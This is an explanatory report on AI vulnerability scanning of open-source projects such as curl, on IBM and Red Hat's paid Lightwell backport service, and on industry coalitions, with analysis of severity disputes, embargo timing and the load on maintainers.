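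Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. Small teams like the two volunteers behind Satchel would therefore get little from it. They need someone to check findings and write patches, and free, unchecked findings would add to their work. Money for such help exists. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others funded in March to help maintainers handle the volume of reports, and calls such commitments a genuine start.

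### What curl received

The best-documented test of the service so far is on curl, Stenberg's project. Curl had been an awkward case for Anthropic since May, when Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in it. But Anthropic later reported a high-severity flaw in curl, which persuaded Stenberg that joining OSS Scanner could be useful, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* explains.

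One of curl's maintainers applied at the end of October. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic's analysis rated one of the 45 medium and the other 44 low. Each had its own report, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg estimates that assessing a claim takes hours to days. Even at two hours each, the 45 would take one person more than two working weeks.

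The curl team published its assessments as it went. VulnCheck reported on 9 November that the team had decided 19 of the first 34 findings were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. By 14 November, the team considered five of the 45 findings to be vulnerabilities and almost all of the rest to be "just bugs". Stenberg writes in a post in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that 41 of the 45 ultimately pointed to an actual problem in the code. Eleven were still waiting for a fix.

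By the count of 14 November, 91% of the scanner's reports described real bugs, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. This probably shows most clearly how Anthropic can report a true-positive rate above 90% while maintainers feel that most of the reports are not worth the alarm. As in May, curl's heavy scanning may have left few serious flaws to find. The share of real vulnerabilities could be higher in a less examined project.

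Stenberg thinks the reports help improve curl. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he objects to the word "slop" for AI-assisted reports in general, because they are typically accurate, though much too wordy. He also opposes ignoring them, since curl's users would remain vulnerable to any real flaws. Some of curl's developers also sell support for the program, which commits them to providing secure releases. But the bugs an AI finds tend to be ones no user has ever run into, and Stenberg thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings stay this trivial.

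The project had already changed how it handles such reports. Since 20 October, curl has dealt with low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and people submitted more than 50 reports that way in the first few weeks. In the process that *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes, each suspected vulnerability gets a label that marks it for assessment, anyone may comment, and the maintainers then label it as a vulnerability of a given severity or as an ordinary bug. They can change their minds if someone makes a convincing case. Attackers can read about a minor flaw before the fix is out, but with dozens of people running similar models on the same code, secrecy was probably not protecting those flaws for long.

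AISLE's work on curl suggests that the way findings are delivered to maintainers matters a lot. The startup, which had questioned Mythos Preview's lead in April, spent about a year searching curl with its own AI tools. Its findings led to 35 published CVEs, more than anyone else has found in the project. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits detailed and accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans", and notes that AISLE's employees also contributed dozens of changes to the code. The totals are not a fair comparison of the two companies' AI, because AISLE had a year and Anthropic's scanner had one pass at code that AISLE had already helped clean up. But AISLE's staff did much of the work that OSS Scanner left to the maintainers.

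### Disputed severity

A wrong severity rating can do almost as much harm as a false finding, because maintainers use the rating to decide which findings need immediate attention. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic acknowledges that its scanner's reports can overstate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

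The outside reviewers fall between the two. In May they agreed with the model's high or critical rating for 69% of the findings they judged valid (1,094 of 1,587). Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers agreed with at most 56% of the model's high or critical ratings (51.3/91.5). Using 56% instead of 69% in the May projection would reduce "nearly 3,900" serious flaws to about 3,150. The total therefore depends on who rates severity, though this estimate is rough because the maintainers and the reviewers rated different sets of findings.

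Garrity suggests that the model may be making a generic judgement, without instructions from someone who knows how to rate severity. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the ledger gives the ratings but not the CVSS factors behind them. Some maintainers may also underrate flaws in their own code. The curl team's open assessments are a good safeguard against that, and Stenberg says one aim of inviting comments is to keep the project honest.

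### Schneier's doubts and the case for human review

In June, Schneier on Security found "something fishy" in Anthropic's data because the company was reporting many flaws and maintainers had patched almost none. Anthropic does not appear to have answered Schneier directly. Since May, it has given a general explanation on its dashboard that independent human review is "the rate limiting step".

Review explains why maintainers have heard about so few of the findings, but not why they have patched so few of the ones they know about. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly, without waiting for an outside firm. For those, the limits are the maintainers' time and the low importance of many of the bugs. When Schneier wrote, the low number of patches was also normal for a few weeks into a 90-day process. It looks worse after seven months, but the data now show where most findings get stuck. Nothing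 in them suggests that Anthropic invented the flaws, and maintainers have confirmed and fixed hundreds.

### Fixes outside the count

None of these totals includes what Glasswing members fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 exceed VulnCheck's count for the whole programme. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing.

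The same applies to any flaws that IBM fixed in AIX, IBM i or its other products, so the 12.4% rate doesn't measure how quickly IBM repairs its own code. Poireault's headline that Glasswing "delivers few fixes" therefore describes only Anthropic's open-source work, and IBM's contribution could be large or negligible without changing any of the numbers.

Anthropic's count also ends when a project releases its fix. Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" does not mean that users have widely installed the patch. Some users first need a backport, which IBM and Red Hat were by then selling through Lightwell.

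## May to December 2026: IBM and Red Hat sell fixes for open-source software

IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell on 28 May 2026, nine days after IBM said it had joined Glasswing. Customers who buy an annual subscription get repaired copies of open-source libraries in the older versions they already run.

Red Hat has long done this for the software it distributes, such as Linux. Ashesh Badani, its chief product officer, said in The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* that the company expanded because customers with access to Mythos had begun to worry about how exposed they were. Red Hat first offered to help with its own distributions, but the customers wanted coverage for every open-source package they used. JPMorganChase, a Glasswing launch partner, was one of eleven financial companies that IBM named as early adopters.

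### $5 billion and 20,000 engineers

IBM described Lightwell as a $5 billion commitment backed by more than 20,000 engineers. It did not say what it would spend the money on, over how many years, or how much of the money was new. It also did not say how many of the engineers were new hires or how much of their time they would spend on Lightwell.

Divided equally among 20,000 engineers, $5 billion comes to $250,000 each, which might pay for only a year or two of full-time work on Lightwell and would leave nothing for computing. IBM's product page calls the engineers "dedicated", but many are probably existing staff who already maintained open-source software and whose work now also goes into Lightwell. The team would still be large, but it would include far fewer than 20,000 additional people.

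The pledge is also an investment in a product. According to Millward's *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (2026), IBM told investors that Lightwell helps open up a multibillion-dollar market.

| Date in 2026 | What IBM and Red Hat announced |
|---|---|
| 28 May | The $5 billion pledge |
| 24 June | A partnership with Palo Alto Networks to block attacks on flaws that customers have not yet patched |
| 8 July | The standard tier, Lightwell Network, goes on sale, and the higher tier, Clearinghouse Premier, opens to selected financial companies |
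| 4 August | Free access for more than 185 research universities and 100 NGOs and think tanks |
| 6 October | General availability of the Clearinghouse, and more than 400 previously unknown flaws fixed |

No comparable expansion appears to have followed by early December.

The free offer in August was for institutions in the United States. IBM (2026) argued that many of them lack the engineers to keep up with the vulnerabilities that AI finds. The institutions get the library of repaired packages, and IBM says it does not need access to their code, data or research. A small company or a university abroad would still have to pay or wait for the public fix.

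### How a backport reaches a bank

Suppose the bank's payments application depends on Courier, a fictional Java library that reads payment messages. If a message refers to a file on the bank's server, Courier opens the file and includes the contents in its reply, so an attacker could use it to read stored passwords. Courier is unlikely to have the same flaw as Satchel, because Java checks memory limits automatically.

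The bank uses Courier 5.2.8. The maintainers fix the flaw in version 6.0, but that release also removes functions that the payments application needs, so the application would stop working if the bank's developers simply switched to 6.0. *A GitHub for maintainers* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how users in this position often *pin* the old version, meaning they tell their build system to keep using it, and never upgrade again.

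With Lightwell, the bank could get the fix without the rest of version 6.0:

1. The bank checks its SBOMs for Courier 5.2.8. Red Hat also provides a tool called Lightwell Lens, which compares an application's dependencies with the Lightwell catalogue, as Red Hat's *Get started with Lightwell Network* explains.
2. Red Hat writes the backport. The relevant change in 6.0 is a few lines that reject references to files. An AI model can draft the same check for 5.2.8, leaving out the other changes, and a person reviews it.
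3. Red Hat tests whether the repaired library still handles ordinary messages as it did before.
4. Red Hat builds the package on its own systems, signs it, and adds an SBOM and a record of how it made the package. The bank can use the signature to confirm that the package came from Red Hat and that nobody has altered it since. The signature cannot show that the fix works.
5. The bank's build system downloads the package. Its developers have already told the system to look in Red Hat's repository (an online store of packages) before the public one, as Red Hat's *Configure your Java build tool to use the Lightwell Network repository* instructs.
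6. Red Hat submits the fix to Courier's maintainers and later publishes the details of the flaw.

The repaired package would be called 5.2.8.rhlw-00001. If Red Hat fixed another flaw in the same version, the number at the end would change to 00002.

Red Hat's *Patch delivery lifecycle* describes the process as fully automated, with new packages arriving the next time the customer builds its application. But Red Hat's *Get started* (2026) says customers choose which version to update. A developer at the bank would therefore probably have to change one line in the application's list of dependencies, then rebuild and test the application. Red Hat cannot do all of this testing because it does not have the bank's code.

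A Red Hat demonstration shows how a customer could automate much of this work. At a fictional company, fixes for 14 CVEs become 298 patches across 29 applications overnight. An AI agent prepares each change and starts the tests. The company's system accepts 286 patches automatically and leaves 12 for a person to approve, including those for a wire-transfer service. In this example, the process takes nine minutes instead of 90 days, but that improvement is illustrative and was not measured.

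### Upgrading or backporting?

Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's developers would need 40 working days to rewrite the application for Courier 6.0 and test it, but only two days to test and install the backport.

| | Upgrade to Courier 6.0 | Install the backport |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the flaw is gone | 40 days | 2 days, once Red Hat has released it |
| Main risk | The new version breaks payments | The bank relies on Red Hat to keep repairing an old version |
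| Other improvements | All those in version 6.0 | None |
| Cost of the software | Free | Annual subscription |

The backport's main benefit is that the application is safe eight working weeks sooner. During those weeks, attackers could work out the flaw from version 6.0. The backport may not save the other 38 days, since the bank may have to upgrade eventually, and a later upgrade could be harder.

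Testing can take up much of the 40 days. Parzygnat (2026), in *Test Lightwell dependency upgrades locally*, says developers lose hours to remote test systems, slow feedback and complicated configurations. A backport changes much less code, so there is less to test and less that can go wrong. It can still fail if the fix relies on another change in version 6.0.

The bank also cannot be sure that Red Hat will repair Courier. Under its *Scope of Coverage*, Red Hat chooses which flaws to fix based on how severe and exploitable they are and how much software they affect. Lightwell Network does not cover ordinary bugs or help with installing patches. Customers who need help can hire IBM, Red Hat or partners such as Accenture and Deloitte at extra cost.

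If no backport is ready, the bank could have a network device block payment messages that refer to files, a temporary safeguard that Palo Alto Networks calls virtual patching.

Similar services existed before Lightwell. The open-source news site FOSS Force compares Lightwell to a service from TuxCare, which has supported outdated operating systems and other software for years. In the site's view, TuxCare's service works with a wider range of Linux systems, while Lightwell has closer ties to IBM and Red Hat and delivers signed packages automatically on a large scale.

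### The two tiers

Lightwell Network is the standard, self-service subscription. Lightwell Clearinghouse, which IBM and Red Hat called Clearinghouse Premier at launch, adds fixes on request and private handling of newly found flaws. Red Hat does not list a price for either tier on its product page and tells customers to contact sales.

| | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
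| Who can join | Any organisation that subscribes | Organisations that Red Hat considers eligible |
| Who chooses what to fix | Red Hat | Red Hat, with requests from customers within an agreed scope |
| New flaws found by customers | No special service | Red Hat checks them and coordinates disclosure |
| Other customers' requests | Not visible | Partly visible, without names |
| Help | Access and setup of the repositories | A technical account manager for security |

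Suppose the bank finds a second flaw in Courier that nobody else has reported. It could send the details to the Clearinghouse and ask for a fix for version 5.2.8. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes the next steps. Red Hat assesses the flaw, writes a patch for that version and coordinates with the upstream project. It then builds and signs the package, and the bank installs it.

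The flaw would be under embargo until publication. In July Red Hat said the Clearinghouse would also coordinate responses to threats within an industry. Other banks could benefit, because several may use the same old library, but Red Hat has not explained how much those banks can see. A notice that an unnamed customer had asked about Courier would reveal less than a description of the flaw, but it could still give a dishonest employee an idea of where to look.

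Reports conflict on who can join the Clearinghouse. In October, Rudra (2026) wrote in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* that any enterprise could now sign up directly. Poireault described it both as available to all customers and as a service for select ones. According to IBM's product page, it was still restricted to preselected customers in late October.

Red Hat's page from November resolves most of this. It calls the Clearinghouse "selective" and says it is generally available to eligible organisations. In software, "general availability" usually means that a product has left its trial phase, not that the seller accepts everyone. So the October change ended the trial and the restriction to preselected customers, but Red Hat still decides who gets in. IBM's page was probably out of date, and Rudra overstated the change by saying any enterprise could join.

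### What Lightwell's figures count

IBM launched Lightwell Network with a catalogue of more than 6,500 repaired "dependencies" (IBM, 2026). In August, IBM described the same 6,500 as package versions and said the total had passed 8,000, so if Red Hat repaired forty versions of Courier, they could count as forty items. Millward reports more than 7,500 "patches" at a date between the launch and the August statement, so IBM and Red Hat may have been counting the same items under three names.

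Counting versions makes some sense, because customers need the fix for the version they run. Julio Guijarro, a Red Hat technology executive, told The Stack that some customers have the same library hundreds of times in different versions and variants. But the total is a poor guide to how many different libraries are covered. Counting versions also makes IBM and Red Hat's forecast that the catalogue will grow from thousands to millions sound more ambitious than it is.

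Some of the 8,000 may not contain a fix. Lightwell has two repositories for each programming language. The "Remediated" one contains libraries with backported fixes, and the "Validated" one contains signed copies that Red Hat rebuilt without changing how they work. IBM's August total was for "validated and remediated package versions", which could mean both repositories combined.

The number of newly found flaws grew much faster than the catalogue. In August, IBM reported fixes for 64 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities, and on 6 October it reported more than 400 in Java libraries alone. If the counts are comparable, Lightwell fixed at least 330 in nine weeks. That would be impressive if many of the flaws were serious, but IBM has not named them.

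It is also unclear whether Lightwell covers Python. The July launch announcement listed Java and Python, but in October Rudra wrote that Python was still on the roadmap, along with JavaScript and .NET. IBM's product page gave Java as the initial focus and listed Python's package index among planned expansions.

Lightwell covered some Python packages from the start. Red Hat's July instructions give working addresses for Validated and Remediated Python repositories, and a demonstration by Red Hat's Naszcyniec includes the Python library cryptography. In a 30 July listing, Red Hat promises backported fixes for "thousands of Java and Python packages" but does not say how many are for Python. The planned expansion is therefore probably broader coverage of Python. Customers with Python applications should check each dependency in Lightwell Lens before subscribing.

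### Who gets the fix first?

The most serious objection to Lightwell is that paying customers can get a fix while everyone else remains exposed. Guijarro told The Stack that Red Hat would fix code for paying members first and then send the fixes upstream. Rudra lists early notice of flaws as a benefit of the Clearinghouse. Pogorelec points out that nonsubscribers who use the same libraries have to wait for the public upstream release.

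Red Hat has not said how long that wait will be. Badani told The Stack that it depends on how quickly customers can patch, whether attackers are already using the flaw, and what regulators expect. Under its general embargo policy, Red Hat prefers embargoes of less than 45 days but defers to the person who found the flaw or the organisation coordinating its disclosure.

Suppose the bank reports its second Courier flaw on 1 September and gets a fix on 10 September. With a 45-day embargo, everyone else might not hear about the flaw until 16 October, about five weeks after the bank got its fix. Traditional embargoes also give some people early knowledge, but these are mainly the finder, the maintainers and the vendors who need time to prepare updates for all their users. The Clearinghouse adds companies that only want to protect themselves.

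In Millward's interview, Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, argued for more secrecy about flaws. Developers could once discuss many flaws openly because exploits were difficult to write. Now that AI can write them easily, Hicks wants to release patches first and share details in smaller trusted groups, as Red Hat already did for the worst flaws. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details, but it does not justify giving patches early only to subscribers.

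An early patch can also reveal the flaw, especially because Red Hat supplies source code with its packages. If Red Hat put the fix in Lightwell Network before disclosure, an attacker could learn about the flaw by subscribing or by breaking into a subscriber's systems. Limiting the fix to the Clearinghouse would make this less likely, but then most paying customers would have to wait too.

It is unclear how often undisclosed fixes reach the Network tier. In late July, the Red Hat customer page for Lightwell Network listed no security advisories. A few days later, IBM said the catalogue included fixes for 64 previously undisclosed flaws. Customers may have received some of these fixes before the public knew about the flaws, or Red Hat may have published its advisories elsewhere.

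Maintainers might learn about flaws in their own libraries after the banks do. Red Hat includes the upstream community among the trusted parties in an embargo, and Poireault writes that Red Hat coordinates with upstream before building a package for the Clearinghouse. But the patch lifecycle for Lightwell Network lists upstream submission after customers have deployed the fix. The order may differ between the two tiers. Red Hat could address this by promising to tell maintainers no later than it tells its customers.

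Still, people who don't subscribe to Lightwell may eventually benefit from it. If Red Hat finds a flaw that nobody else would have found for years and the library's maintainers accept its fix, every user of the library can install it. Non-subscribers would be worse off only if attackers learned of the flaw from subscribers' early patch or found it independently during the delay.

### More patches for maintainers to review

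Red Hat says it follows an "upstream-always" model, in which it submits its security fixes to the original projects. A tested patch leaves a maintainer less work than a vulnerability report alone, but someone still has to review it.

Robertson (2026), in *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, urges companies to budget for the review of proposed changes, and points to work funded by the PHP Foundation and Debian's long-term support project. IBM lists upstream maintenance among the jobs of its 20,000 engineers. If some of them also reviewed other people's patches, Lightwell could reduce the load on maintainers. Badani told The Stack that Red Hat might join projects where it had little presence before, but neither company has said how many engineers it has assigned to such work.

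Open-source projects may not accept some backports. Courier's maintainers have already fixed the first flaw in version 6.0. If they no longer support version 5.2, they have no reason to review a patch for it. The bank's second flaw, however, may also affect version 6.0. If it does, Red Hat would have to offer a patch for the current code, which might look quite different from the one for 5.2.8.

IBM promises to contribute only "applicable" fixes upstream, perhaps because of cases like these. The word makes it impossible to tell how many of the 400 fixes maintainers should have received. Neither IBM nor Red Hat appears to have published how many fixes Lightwell has submitted, how many of those maintainers have accepted, or how long acceptance took.

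Red Hat's upstream-always model commits it to sending fixes to open-source projects, but without this data, outsiders can't tell how many of those fixes the projects adopt. Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to calculate how often its open-source reports have led to patches, even though the rate is only about an eighth. IBM and Red Hat could publish the same totals without revealing any flaw still under embargo.

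### Could the private versions drift?

Every package with the "rhlw" suffix differs slightly from anything the upstream project has released. One small patch is easy to track, but after ten, 5.2.8.rhlw-00010 would be a separate version of Courier that only Lightwell customers use and that the original maintainers may not be able to support.

Badani told The Stack that Red Hat does not want to own *forks* (separately maintained copies of a project) while it waits for slow maintainers. But under its support policy, Red Hat promises to maintain a fix that the upstream project has not accepted, until the project accepts a suitable one. This is sensible, since customers would otherwise lose the fix, but Red Hat has to maintain a small fork until the maintainers decide.

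Suppose Courier's maintainers reject Red Hat's patch for the second flaw because it blocks a feature that some users need, and instead fix the flaw in version 6.1 by making the feature optional. The bank's copy would still block the feature, and the bank might not discover the difference until it upgraded. The policy also does not make clear whether a fix in 6.1 would end Red Hat's duty to maintain its own patch for 5.2.8. Red Hat separately promises in the policy to backport fixes to older versions, so the bank would probably stay covered, but it should ask before signing.

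Private versions can also cause errors in security tools. A scanner that recognises only the number 5.2.8 might report that the bank still has the flaw. Where appropriate, Red Hat publishes machine-readable data when it discloses a flaw, which scanners can use to check whether a particular package is affected.

Lightwell Network uses a certificate to check that a customer is a member, so if the bank stopped paying, it would presumably get no more fixes for Courier 5.2.8. It would then have to do the upgrade it had put off, find another supplier such as TuxCare, or accept the risk of running it without fixes. The upgrade might be harder the longer the bank had relied on backports.

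### Akrites and Daybreak

Lightwell mainly serves its customers. On 25 June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a project meant to organise the repair of critical open-source software for everyone. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* lists IBM, Red Hat, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the founding members, along with Citi and JPMorganChase, which were also early adopters of Lightwell.

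Akrites has a shared security incident response team and a standard process for coordinated disclosure, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites planned to start accepting AI-generated vulnerability reports that month. If four companies found the same flaw in Courier, Akrites could in principle combine their reports and send the maintainers one patch. Lightwell could then adapt that patch for customers with older versions.

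Microsoft's Sandy Gupta described a similar division of labour when Lightwell launched. Gupta said Microsoft was already working with IBM and Red Hat in Akrites and would extend that work to Lightwell so that fixes reached customers quickly. Akrites could also address the objection about early access if Red Hat reported every new flaw to Akrites at the same time as it told customers, but Red Hat has not said that it will.

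Red Hat says it is joining Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. Daybreak helps participants use advanced AI models to find flaws. In May IBM also cited lessons from another OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Models from these programmes could find flaws for Lightwell to fix, but Red Hat says only that it uses "frontier and open AI models" and has not linked any particular fix to Daybreak.

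The groups overlap and sometimes compete. Chainguard, a software security company and founding member of Akrites, also leads Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies. By late June, Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media. It too plans to combine duplicate reports before they reach maintainers, and to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before it discloses the flaws. Rebuilding projects before disclosure raises the same question of who gets the repaired versions first.

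Badani expects two or three such groups to survive. Until then, Badani told The Stack, the groups will duplicate some effort, so maintainers could receive the same fix from several of them.
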